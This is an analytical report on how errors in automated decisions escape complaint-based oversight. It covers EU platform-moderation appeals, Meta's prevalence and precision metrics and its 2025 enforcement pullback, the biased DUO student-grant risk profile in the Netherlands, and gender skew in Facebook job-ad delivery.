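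Platforms still notify the two sides differently. They tell an author when they remove a post, without the author having to ask. They tell someone that a post will stay up only if that person had already found and reported it. A woman pictured in the post who hasn't reported it isn't told.

Most disputes end inside the companies. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and about 30% were reversed, according to European Commission figures released in February 2026 and summarized by eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. The outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, about one for every 90,000 internal complaints.

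### Who takes cases to Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. The service is free for users. In the year to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

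| What the platform had done | Eligible disputes | Cases in which reviewers saw the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a post | about 2,000 | about 590 | 52% |
| Left a post up | nearly 5,000 | about 2,160 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favor by default. It did so in 72% of its decisions. If it counted those, the platforms would have lost 88% of the time, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was right. Removed posts are hard to review without the platform's help because only the platform still has them. A post that is still up can be easier to review because the reviewers can follow the user's link.

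Users chose which cases to bring, and nobody brings the billions of harmless posts that platforms correctly leave alone, so the 63% does not mean that platforms are worse at leaving posts up than at taking them down. More than 1,000 of the 2,160 cases came from three organizations that work on hate speech: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and the Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time, so its rate for everyone else was a little under 60%.

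These organizations are why the mix of disputes differs so much from the Oversight Board's early appeals. At the Centre, 39% of eligible disputes asked for the removal of a post and 16% asked for the return of the user's own post. Another 44% wanted an account back, so most disputes still came from people defending their own content or accounts. An organization that looks for hate speech, knows the rules and files complaints in bulk can file many of the complaints that individual victims don't. In March 2026 another organization, Vigilia Tech, filed hundreds of disputes over racist comments on Instagram about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes by the time of its report and found that the comments broke Meta's rules in all 20.

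Where no organization does this, few cases arrive. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed about 1,430 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech but only 79 on harassment and bullying, although bullying usually has a particular victim. Those victims may have got what they wanted from the platform, not known about the Centre, or preferred not to show the post to another stranger, but the case counts don't show which explanation is right. The Centre has said that its reports will over time become a "heatmap" of the platforms' most common mistakes. For now, the reports also reflect where the complainants are. Belgium sent the most eligible disputes per head, and Slovakia came fifth.

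Winning a case often doesn't get a post removed. The Centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organizations' disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Several of the racist football comments were still on Instagram when the Centre published its report. Thomas Hughes, its chief executive, told Courthouse News that it was up to regulators to decide when such failures became a systemic compliance issue (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

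### Douek's argument and Klonick's reply

Even if the platforms carried out every decision, regulators might learn little from the cases about how well moderation works overall. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) criticized what she called the standard picture, in which a platform writes rules like a legislature, moderators apply them to one post after another, and users appeal as they would to a higher court. She argued that lawmakers who believe this picture give users more procedural rights, which results in "accountability theatre". She proposed treating moderation as mass administration and regulating the decisions that platforms make before anyone posts.

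Platforms must choose a threshold for removing posts. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its systems also blocked volunteers who were making masks. A looser rule would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. An appeal can restore one volunteer's post, but it can't settle which mistake Facebook should prefer, because the counterfeit mask ads a looser rule would allow are not part of the case. Platforms also move the threshold on purpose. Douek told Hendrix that before some elections and during periods of unrest, Facebook enforced its rules more aggressively and accepted that it would remove more harmless posts.

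Some violations can't be seen by reviewing a single post. In 2016, Russian operatives promoted a coloring book of Bernie Sanders, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The picture broke no rule, but the accounts promoting it were secretly working together.

Kate Klonick, a law professor whose work Douek had cited as an example of the standard picture, objected in a 2023 reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, that no such picture existed. According to Klonick, none of the eight works Douek had based it on described moderation so crudely, and scholars had been writing about moderation as a system for two decades. She also argued that individual decisions are parts of the system, so anyone who takes systems seriously has to get them right too. She worried that presenting the choice as one between systems and individual decisions could undo protections for users that advocates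 had struggled to win, and she was wary of Douek's proposal to have a new government agency supervise the process.

Klonick's point that individual cases belong to the system has some support in the Oversight Board's record. After the breast cancer case, Meta improved its software's ability to recognize the context of such pictures. In 30 days in early 2023, 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed went to human reviewers instead. One complaint thus helped protect many people who never complained. But the case began with an author who had lost a post, and it did not show how many other harmless pictures the classifier was removing or how many harmful ones it was missing. Klonick's criticism of how Douek described other scholars does not refute that part of Douek's argument. A regulator who wants to know how many harmful posts stay up needs to look at posts that nobody has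 complained about.

### Counting views instead of complaints

For several years Facebook's best-known measure was the *proactive rate*. Of the violating posts Facebook acted on, this was the share it had found before a user reported them. By 2021 the rate for hate speech was over 97%. But a platform that removed 100 hateful posts, 97 of them before any user report, would have a rate of 97% whether it missed 10,000 others or none. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this and called prevalence its most important metric.

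*Prevalence* is the share of all views that are views of posts that break the rules:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated total views

Facebook (2019) compared measuring prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company draws a sample of views, people label each post as violating or not, and statisticians estimate the share for the whole platform. If prevalence is 0.07%, users see a violating post seven times in every 10,000 views, or 700,000 times in every billion. This is the same kind of sample review used for welfare benefits. It can catch a violating joke in a closed group or a fake clip that everyone believed, as long as the post turns up in the sample and the labelers recognize it as a violation.

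Violations are so rare that samples have to be very large. To estimate a prevalence of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points with 95% confidence, a simple random sample would need about 1.15 million labeled views. Meta says in its description of the metric that it reduces uncertainty by sampling more heavily where violations are more common. For the rarest kinds of violation, it publishes only an upper limit on prevalence. Two people may label the same view, and a third settles any disagreement.

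The estimate rests on the assumption that a post does harm in proportion to its views. That is reasonable for a gory video but much less so for bullying. A clip of a street fight that 400,000 people scroll past counts 10,000 times as much as a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl that 40 classmates see. The measure also leaves out private messages, where much bullying presumably takes place. Meta can use it to estimate how many violations people saw, but not to find the ones outside the sample.

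### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content. It had been taking down millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many errors while it worked on them. It also raised the classifiers' thresholds for removing content and sometimes required several reviewers to agree. Meta kept searching for illegal and severe content, but for less severe violations it would rely more on users to report posts, a partial shift from what McCubbins and Schwartz call patrols to what they call fire alarms.

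Meta also ended its fact-checking program in the United States and narrowed its rule on hateful conduct to allow some statements about immigration and gender that it used to remove.

Suppose a platform has a million posts, 10,000 of which break its rules, and it raises its threshold for removing posts so that it removes half as many as before. Suppose also that one in five authors whose posts are wrongly removed complains, and that one in 100 of the harmful posts left up leads to a complaint.

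| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 1,500 | 500 |
| Harmful posts left up | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| All errors | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Complaints from authors | 300 | 100 |
| Complaints about posts left up | 15 | 55 |
| All complaints | 315 | 155 |

Errors double while complaints halve, and the share of removals that were correct, which Meta calls *precision*, rises from 85% to 90%. As with the benefits agency's second system, the higher threshold may still be the better policy, but neither complaints nor precision would measure the harm from the additional posts it leaves up.

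Meta reported fewer removals, appeals and restored posts in the first quarter of 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals fell by as much as 50%. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) raised the reduction to more than 75%. The trade publication Social Media Today pointed out that a company that enforces its rules less will inevitably make fewer mistakes, and SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, said the improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. If removals and mistakes both fell by half, the share of removals that were mistakes would not have changed.

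Meta later began to publish its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. It estimates this from a random sample of removed content, much as it estimates prevalence, so the figure doesn't depend on authors to appeal (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Worldwide precision in the third quarter of 2025 was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong, compared with Meta's estimate of one or two in ten for December 2024. That suggests a real improvement, but its size is uncertain because the earlier estimate was rough and left out large spam attacks.

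### What happened to harmful posts

If most of the removals that Meta stopped making had been correct, and the posts left up drew an ordinary number of views, people should have seen many more violating posts. In the example above, prevalence would rise from about 0.15% to 0.55%. But Meta reported that prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. It had been higher in 2022, at 0.08–0.09% (Bickert, 2022, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*).

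This is good evidence against a large increase in harmful posts, though it has several possible explanations. Many of the former removals may have been mistakes, the posts may have had few viewers, or users may have reported them quickly. For hateful conduct, the narrower rule would also lower the figure, because a post that Meta now allows no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it.

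Meta blamed the small rise in bullying on a burst of sharing in March. That may be right, but the new policy could still have contributed, because a burst of bullying will reach more people if the platform waits for somebody to report it. The two ranges also meet at 0.07%, so the true change may have been close to zero.

The effect is harder to see because Meta measured its reduction in mistakes in the United States, whereas the prevalence figures are worldwide. If Americans account for 10% of views and bullying was equally common everywhere, at 0.065%, a doubling in the United States alone would have raised the worldwide figure to 0.0715%, which Meta would have reported as 0.07–0.08%. The published change is therefore consistent both with a doubling of bullying in the United States and with no effect there.

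The clearest evidence of a cost concerns violent and graphic content on Facebook, because Meta itself connected part of the increase to the policy.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter 2025 | rose again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
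| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to the software that detects it |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the January policy does not explain all of the increase. When labelers learn to spot more violations, the figure rises even if users see the same posts as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) shows that this had already happened before the policy changed. Measured bullying on Facebook also rose in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to labeling. Its reports since then have not listed bullying among the violations whose prevalence changed noticeably.

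Meta could have separated these causes by having the newly trained labelers relabel an old sample, or by keeping the old thresholds for a random tenth of posts and comparing the two groups. The summaries it published with its reports contain no such comparison, so outsiders have only a before-and-after record from a period when the policy, the rules, the labeling and the news all changed.

### Meta's case for removing less

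If Meta removed two million pieces of content a day and one or two in ten removals were mistakes, it would wrongly remove 200,000 to 400,000 pieces daily. Users can appeal, but many don't, and the penalties add up. The Oversight Board has warned that violations recorded by automated systems can accumulate so quickly that an account is disabled. A user who then turns to Appeals Centre Europe will probably get a default decision but not the account back, because Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

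When Meta audited its classifiers, it was also looking for errors without waiting for complaints, as Mashaw had asked the welfare agencies to do. It kept searching for the most severe violations and kept hiding bullying from teenagers whether or not anyone reported it. Prevalence was low before the change and mostly stayed low afterward. Someone who thinks a platform should hesitate to silence people could reasonably conclude from these figures that the tradeoff was worthwhile.

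Meta also argues that better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while the precision of its enforcement held steady. Meta credits the fall to its use of large language models.

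That result needs an outside check, because Meta was changing how it measured prevalence at about the same time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. If the models that measure violations have the same weaknesses as the models that remove them, a harmful post that the removal models miss will stay up and will probably be counted as harmless in the estimate.

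## Dutch student grants: a hidden score that chose whom to investigate

From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays Dutch student grants used a risk score to choose whom to investigate. A student who lost part of her grant after a home visit received a decision and could object to it, but she had never heard of the score that led to the visit. Thousands of students objected to the agency's findings, and hardly any of them questioned how it had chosen them.

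The agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, because their costs are higher. Before 2015 the difference could reach about €2,000 a year. Students who live with relatives or friends qualify too. Some registered at such an address while still living with their parents. After press reports and questions in parliament in 2009, the government promised to act.

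A change in the law made misuse easier to prove. Until 2012 DUO had to show that a student lived with her parents, but after that it only had to show that she did not live at her registered address. It could then reclaim the extra grant and add a fine of up to half the amount, or up to the full amount for a second offense.

### From the score to the home visit

In 2023 the education ministry asked the consulting firm PwC to investigate the checks. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) reconstructs them from 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents.

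The risk profile gave students points based on three facts: their age, their type of education, and the distance between their registered address and their parents' home. Younger students got more points than older ones, vocational students more than university students, and students close to their parents more than those far away. DUO added up the points, and an employee sorted the students in each region from the highest total to the lowest. An 18-year-old vocational student living with her aunt, 900 meters from her parents, would be near the top, while a 23-year-old university student in a student house 80 kilometers from her parents would be near the bottom.

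The employee then worked down the list and looked up details such as the size of each student's home and who else lived there. DUO's instructions ruled out visits to students in student housing or care institutions, students with a child, and students living with a partner. Reasons for a visit included registration with relatives and too many residents for the size of the home. Beyond these criteria, staff had a lot of freedom, and PwC concluded that nobody could reproduce their choices afterward.

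Outside inspectors made the visits and looked at the student's room and belongings. If they could not get in, they took statements from people who knew the situation. A DUO employee read the inspector's report and decided whether the student had misused the grant. The same small group of staff did the desk study, chose whom to visit and made the final decision. Colleagues checked each other's work only when someone felt the need.

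In 2017 the score ruled out 98% of students. Staff did a desk study of the rest and sent inspectors to 36% of them, and DUO found a wrong address in about 40% of those visits. So of every 10,000 students with the grant, about 200 reached the desk study, 72 got a visit and 29 lost the extra money.

### What DUO told the student

| Step | What DUO did | What the student knew |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Paid the larger grant to students registered away from their parents | That misuse could lead to repayment and a fine |
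| Score | Ranked students by age, education and distance | Nothing about her own score |
| Desk study | Looked up more data and chose whom to visit | Nothing, as far as PwC's account shows |
| Home visit | Sent an inspector | That she did not have to cooperate |
| Decision | Reclaimed money and could add a fine if it found misuse | The outcome, and that she could object |

The criteria themselves were public. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then education minister, pointed out in his *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) that the government had sent them to parliament when the checks began. But few students read parliamentary papers, and government auditors found that DUO had never written a description of how the profile worked. The information DUO gave students about their personal data therefore left out the profile, and PwC concluded that this kept them from using their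 right to object to profiling.

A student who opened the door to an inspector might have thought that a neighbor had reported her, or that DUO eventually checked everyone.

### What objections and court cases could examine

Suppose inspectors visited three students. Anna had lied about her address, and DUO fined her. She could object, but the finding was correct, so a reviewer who asked only where she lived would reject the objection. Ben lived where he said he did, but the inspector saw few of his belongings there, and DUO fined him too. He could object and send in rent receipts as evidence. Clara showed the inspector her room and kept her grant. DUO had made no decision against her, so she had nothing to object to. All three may have been selected for a visit for reasons that had little to do with misuse, but only Ben had any prospect of winning an objection.

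The courts examined how DUO collected its evidence. In 2016 the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled that DUO could not use inspectors who lacked the proper authority, so students won cases from the preceding period. A 2017 case concerned DUO's use of travel records from public transport cards. The company that held the records stopped supplying them, although a higher court later allowed the practice. These rulings helped students whom DUO had already accused, but none dealt with why DUO had sent an inspector to one address rather than another.

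About 2,000 students filed objections in 2014, 2019, 2021 and 2022 alone. A manual search of the files in 2023 found only two cases in eleven years that raised profiling or how DUO selected students. DUO handled objections on paper, so nobody could easily look for patterns in them. PwC recommended a standard online form, partly for that reason.

The main obstacle to challenging the selection was a lack of evidence, since a court was willing to consider the issue once others had exposed it. According to *DUO CUB*, a project page by the auditing organization Algorithm Audit, a Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from a check that indirectly discriminates is invalid. A student who had made the same argument in 2015 would have had only her own case to show the judge. Stewart similarly found that people who challenged algorithms in court rarely won without evidence about the system.

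### How comparing cases revealed the pattern

In the summer of 2022 a Dutch press agency for higher education won a grant to investigate the appearance of racism in DUO's checks. In April 2023 journalists asked DUO for its documents on how it selected and investigated suspected fraud. That June the broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Investico reported on 376 cases, drawing on interviews with 32 lawyers who had represented the accused students. In 97% of the cases, the students had ethnic minority roots (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

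That is about 365 of the 376. Even if all the students had been in vocational education, where 53% of grant holders had a migration background in 2019, the expected number would be about 200. The pattern was much harder to explain away across 32 lawyers than it would have been for one lawyer with a dozen such clients, who might have attributed it to her neighborhood or reputation.

The 97% figure could not show what caused the pattern. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample of those DUO accuses, and the figure would also be high if these students had broken the rules more often. But it gave the government a reason to investigate. DUO stopped using the risk profile that month and began choosing students for checks at random.

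DUO and the ministry had received earlier warnings. PwC found that a steering group knew in February 2010, before the checks began, that the method mainly picked out vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A handover document from that June said that misuse seemed more common among minority groups, such as students of Moroccan descent, and listed this as a communication risk. The next version left those sentences out. In 2013, DUO's own team recorded "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. In 2022, the minister asked DUO about its selection methods. DUO replied that it saw no sign of criteria rooted in nationality but that an outside party should investigate, and no such investigation followed.

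Until 2017, DUO reported to the ministry each year, mainly on costs, recovered money and the share of visited students who lost the extra grant, and by those measures the checks were working.

### Estimating who had a migration background

DUO did not record students' origins, and PwC could not get that information in time. PwC therefore matched each student's postcode with official neighborhood figures. It compared students from neighborhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background with all other students. About a quarter of students were in the first group.

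PwC judged the selection by a rule that American agencies have used since 1978. It divided the majority's chance of selection by the minority's and treated a result below 80% as disproportionate. In the 2017 desk study, 40% of the students whom staff chose for a visit lived in the high-migration neighborhoods, compared with 31% of those they passed over. Since staff chose 36% of students overall, these figures imply that they chose about 33% of the students from other neighborhoods and 42% of those from high-migration ones. The ratio is 78%, just under the threshold. PwC found that the desk study failed the test in every year it examined, while the score failed it in some years.

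Postcode is an imprecise measure of a student's origin, so comparing neighborhoods tends to understate differences between groups. If half the students in high-migration neighborhoods and 15% of those elsewhere have a migration background, and DUO is six times as likely to check students with that background as other students, it would be only twice as likely to check a student in a high-migration neighborhood as one elsewhere.

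In May 2024 better data confirmed that the gap was larger. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's records to students' and parents' countries of birth and released group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which DUO commissioned, analyzed data on more than 300,000 grant holders. The table gives the share of students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was.

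| Stage | 2014: students | 2014: non-European background | 2019: students | 2019: non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with the grant | 248,650 | 22% | 50,230 | about 39% |
| High-risk score | 42,800 | 36% | 14,850 | 38% |
| Chosen for a check | 2,810 | 63% | 740 | 69% |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86% | 330 | 76% |
| Objections that year | 1,290 | 85% | 280 | 79% |

(The 2019 population is smaller because new university students had lost the grant in 2015, while vocational students kept it.)

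In 2014 the profile was twice as likely to give a high-risk rating to a student with a non-European background as to a student of Dutch origin. The difference came from type of education and distance from parents. About 63% of students in the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% at research universities, and students with a non-European background more often lived close to their parents. Age slightly reduced the difference, because these students tended to be older.

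The larger distortion came when staff chose from the list. Among students with a high score in 2014, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick one with a non-European background. Across the whole selection process, the ratio was 6.2. In 2019 the profile no longer put these students in the high-risk group more often, partly because DUO placed many of them in an "unknown" category when it had no address for their parents. They were still 3.6 times as likely to be checked.

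Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the bias arose at this stage. The instructions may explain some of it. Residents of Dutch student houses usually choose their new housemates, and PwC cited research showing that this can shut out some groups. If so, a rule that spared student houses would have spared mostly students without a migration background.

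### Unfair selection and wrong findings

None of this proves that DUO accused innocent students. It may have picked people unfairly and still been right about where they lived.

The evidence of unfair selection is strong. In 2014 and 2017 DUO also visited students chosen at random, which gave PwC a comparison group that the profile had not selected. Among those who had gone through a desk study and had not misused the grant, staff selected 86% of students from high-migration neighborhoods for a visit and 63% of the others. The samples were small, but a difference in misuse cannot explain this gap because all the students compared had followed the rules. In the 2014 records, students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

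The evidence on wrong findings is much less clear. The shares in the table imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of its 2014 visits to students with a non-European background and 16% of its visits to everyone else. In 2019 the rates were about a half and a third, respectively. Staff may have had better grounds for choosing the students with a non-European background, or inspectors and DUO's decision makers may have been more inclined to disbelieve them. Algorithm Audit could not determine which explanation was right, or whether misuse was more common in one group, because the random samples were too small. PwC saw no significant distortion at this stage in most years, but it had only postcodes to work with. In an internal note on the new data, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap acknowledged that the bias seemed to extend to the home visits.

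Algorithm Audit also found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. This is only weak evidence against one group having received many more plainly wrong findings, because the reviewers relied on the same inspectors' reports. The journalists had found sizable problems with the visits and the interviews with neighbors, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Some of the findings were probably wrong, but nobody has re-examined the files to see how many.

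### Students who broke the rules and were never checked

The profile had missed 74% of the students in the random samples who had misused the grant. It had flagged the other 26%, along with about 24% of the students who had followed the rules, so at this step DUO might have done nearly as well by choosing students at random. Dijkgraaf acknowledged that age and education had too little predictive value, and that distance had some, but only at certain distances and for students in higher education.

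In 2014 staff chose 1.1% of grant holders for a check. If 3% of students, or about 7,500 people, had misused the grant, DUO would have caught around one in six. The others would have kept up to €2,000 a year and had no reason to complain. A student who registered at a student house but slept at her parents' home was especially unlikely to be caught, because the instructions kept inspectors from visiting her.

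Unfair selection therefore also determined who kept a favorable error. If two students broke the same rule in the same month, the one in a vocational course who lived near her parents was far more likely to be penalized. She could not cite the other student's case in her defense because she had no way of knowing about it.

### Apology and repayment

On 1 March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologized on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. About 26,800 students had received a home visit since 2012, and DUO had found misuse in roughly a third of cases. That November, according to the Dutch technology publication Computable, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had processed the data unlawfully.

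The government then decided to reverse every financial measure that DUO had taken on the basis of the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). *DUO CUB* gives the cost as €61 million for more than 10,000 students, or about €6,000 each. The government could not sort out the cases one by one, so it settled them all in the students' favor, as happened with the English exam grades of 2020. Both Ben, who had told the truth about his address, and Anna, who had lied about hers, would get their money back.

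Clara had paid nothing, so there was nothing to return to her. In a March 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member of the liberal party VVD asked whether a student whose visit had found nothing wrong should still receive damages. *Aanbieden Kamerbrief schadeafhandeling CUB aan RSDI* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026) shows that two years later the ministry was preparing a letter to parliament on settling damages. Someone like Clara can receive compensation only because outsiders established what had happened to students as a group, since her own file would have shown a routine visit and a correct result.

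Dijkgraaf kept random checks as a temporary measure. He argued that, compared with a profile that works well, they find little of the misuse and send inspectors to more students who have done nothing wrong, so he wanted a new, properly tested risk-based method. A state commission on discrimination has since advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Dijkgraaf is right that a good profile would catch more misuse, but without some random checks DUO could not test a new profile either, because it would learn only about the students the profile selected.

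## Job ads and hiring scores: people who never learn a decision was made

The Dutch students whom a hidden score selected for a check at least met an inspector at the door. If a platform shows an employer's ad for mechanics to other people and shows a woman an ad for shoes instead, she has no sign that a decision was made.

### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

An employer advertising a job on Facebook supplies the text and picture, sets a budget and specifies an audience, which may be every adult in a region. The budget rarely covers the whole audience, so Facebook chooses which of them see the ad. Researchers call this choice *ad delivery* and the employer's choice of audience *targeting*.

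The platform chooses by auction. Each time a space opens in someone's feed, it compares the ads aimed at that person and shows the one with the highest value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner uses:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

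The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a given person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad itself. Meta's software usually sets the bid too, within the employer's budget.

Suppose the bid for the mechanic's job is $10 and the quality score is 0.01. The software predicts from past clicks that Tom has a 1.2% chance of clicking and Maria a 0.8% chance. The ad is worth 10 × 0.012 + 0.01 = 0.13 in Tom's feed and 0.09 in Maria's. If the shoe ad is worth 0.11 in both, Tom sees the job and Maria sees the shoes. This small difference in predicted interest is enough to change which ad they see, even if the software has no data on Maria's gender.

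Maria may have missed a job she would have got, but nothing on her screen shows that an auction took place. The employer doesn't know about her either, because the platform gives it totals by age and gender, not a list of the people who were passed over. If the software overestimated Tom's interest, the error helped him, so he has no reason to complain.

Even if Maria found out, she could hardly prove that the error had harmed her. If an ad reaches 1,500 people from an audience of 15,000 men and 15,000 women, and 90% of the people it reaches are men, then it reaches 150 women. An even split would have reached 750, so the skew kept 600 women from seeing the ad. But 14,850 women did not see it, and most of them would have missed it anyway, so each has about a 4% chance of being among the 600.

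### Testing delivery with paired ads

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found the skew by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They ran ads that differed in one respect at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compared who saw them. Because the ads faced the same rival advertisers, competition could not explain a difference in who saw each ad.

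The same ad reached different audiences depending on its budget. The cheapest campaigns reached audiences that were more than 55% men, and the most expensive reached audiences that were less than 45% men, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. The picture had a larger effect. To test whether viewers' reactions caused it, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square while the software could still read the image. When the ads were targeted at all American users, the male pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men and the female ones about 45%, whether or not people could see the pictures. Facebook's software was evidently choosing who saw the ads before anyone had responded to them.

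Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different photographs for each. The audience was 90% male for the lumber ads, 85% female for the supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for the taxi driver ads. The researchers could not tell which feature of an ad caused the skew, and they did not claim that all job ads behaved like theirs. They also distinguished skew from discrimination, since few people would object if more women than men saw an ad for cosmetics.

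A platform could answer that it shows jobs to the people best qualified for them, which American law allows. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defense in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different mixes of men and women. For example, most Domino's pizza drivers are men, while most Instacart grocery drivers are women. If qualifications determined who saw the ads, the two ads should reach similar audiences. On Facebook, the audiences differed in ways that qualifications could not explain. The same test found no gender skew on LinkedIn, so a platform can apparently deliver job ads without much of it, though the test may have been too small to detect it.

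These audits probably understate differences by race. Facebook reports the age and gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so auditors infer race from other data, such as where viewers live. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows mathematically that inference errors shrink the measured skew and can hide it, as happened when the first study of the Dutch student checks used postcodes.

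### The Dutch and French rulings

Organizations, rather than people who had missed an ad, brought the first European cases. In 2023 the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the campaign group Global Witness asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to examine Facebook's job ads. Their evidence came from the same kind of experiment. Global Witness had placed nine neutrally worded ads for real vacancies and asked Facebook to show them to adults in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads*.

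MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives figures from the wider set of tests, which included other countries. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for typically female ones such as preschool teacher.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to an account by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, the Institute reasoned that showing job ads is a service and so falls under equal treatment law. It found that the experiments created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had the burden of rebutting and did not. It also held that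 Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract what it finds.

Shifting the burden this way removes two of the obstacles Maria faces. The complainants did not have to identify a woman who had missed a job or explain an algorithm that only Meta could inspect. The Institute asked whether the pattern existed and whether Meta could justify it.

On 10 October that year, the French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, also found indirect discrimination by sex in Facebook's job ads algorithm, and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Two women's organizations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained together with Global Witness, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the finding, and a spokesperson said the company was considering its options (Reuters, *Meta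 rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither body's ruling binds Meta as a court judgment would, and neither gave any individual woman a remedy, because none was a party.

### What the US settlement required

In the United States the government brought the case. The housing department accused Facebook in 2019 of enabling discrimination in housing ads, and in 2022 Meta settled with the Justice Department. Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. If men receive 50% of all the ads shown to the eligible audience but only 40% of the showings of one ad, the software adjusts the bids to move showings toward men. The measure of the gap is

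variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

so the example has a variance of ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. For ads with at least 1,000 showings, the settlement required a variance by gender of 10% or less in 91.7% of ads, and a variance by estimated race of 10% or less in 81%. An outside reviewer, which Meta pays and the Justice Department has to accept, checks the results every four months. Court oversight was to last until June 2026.

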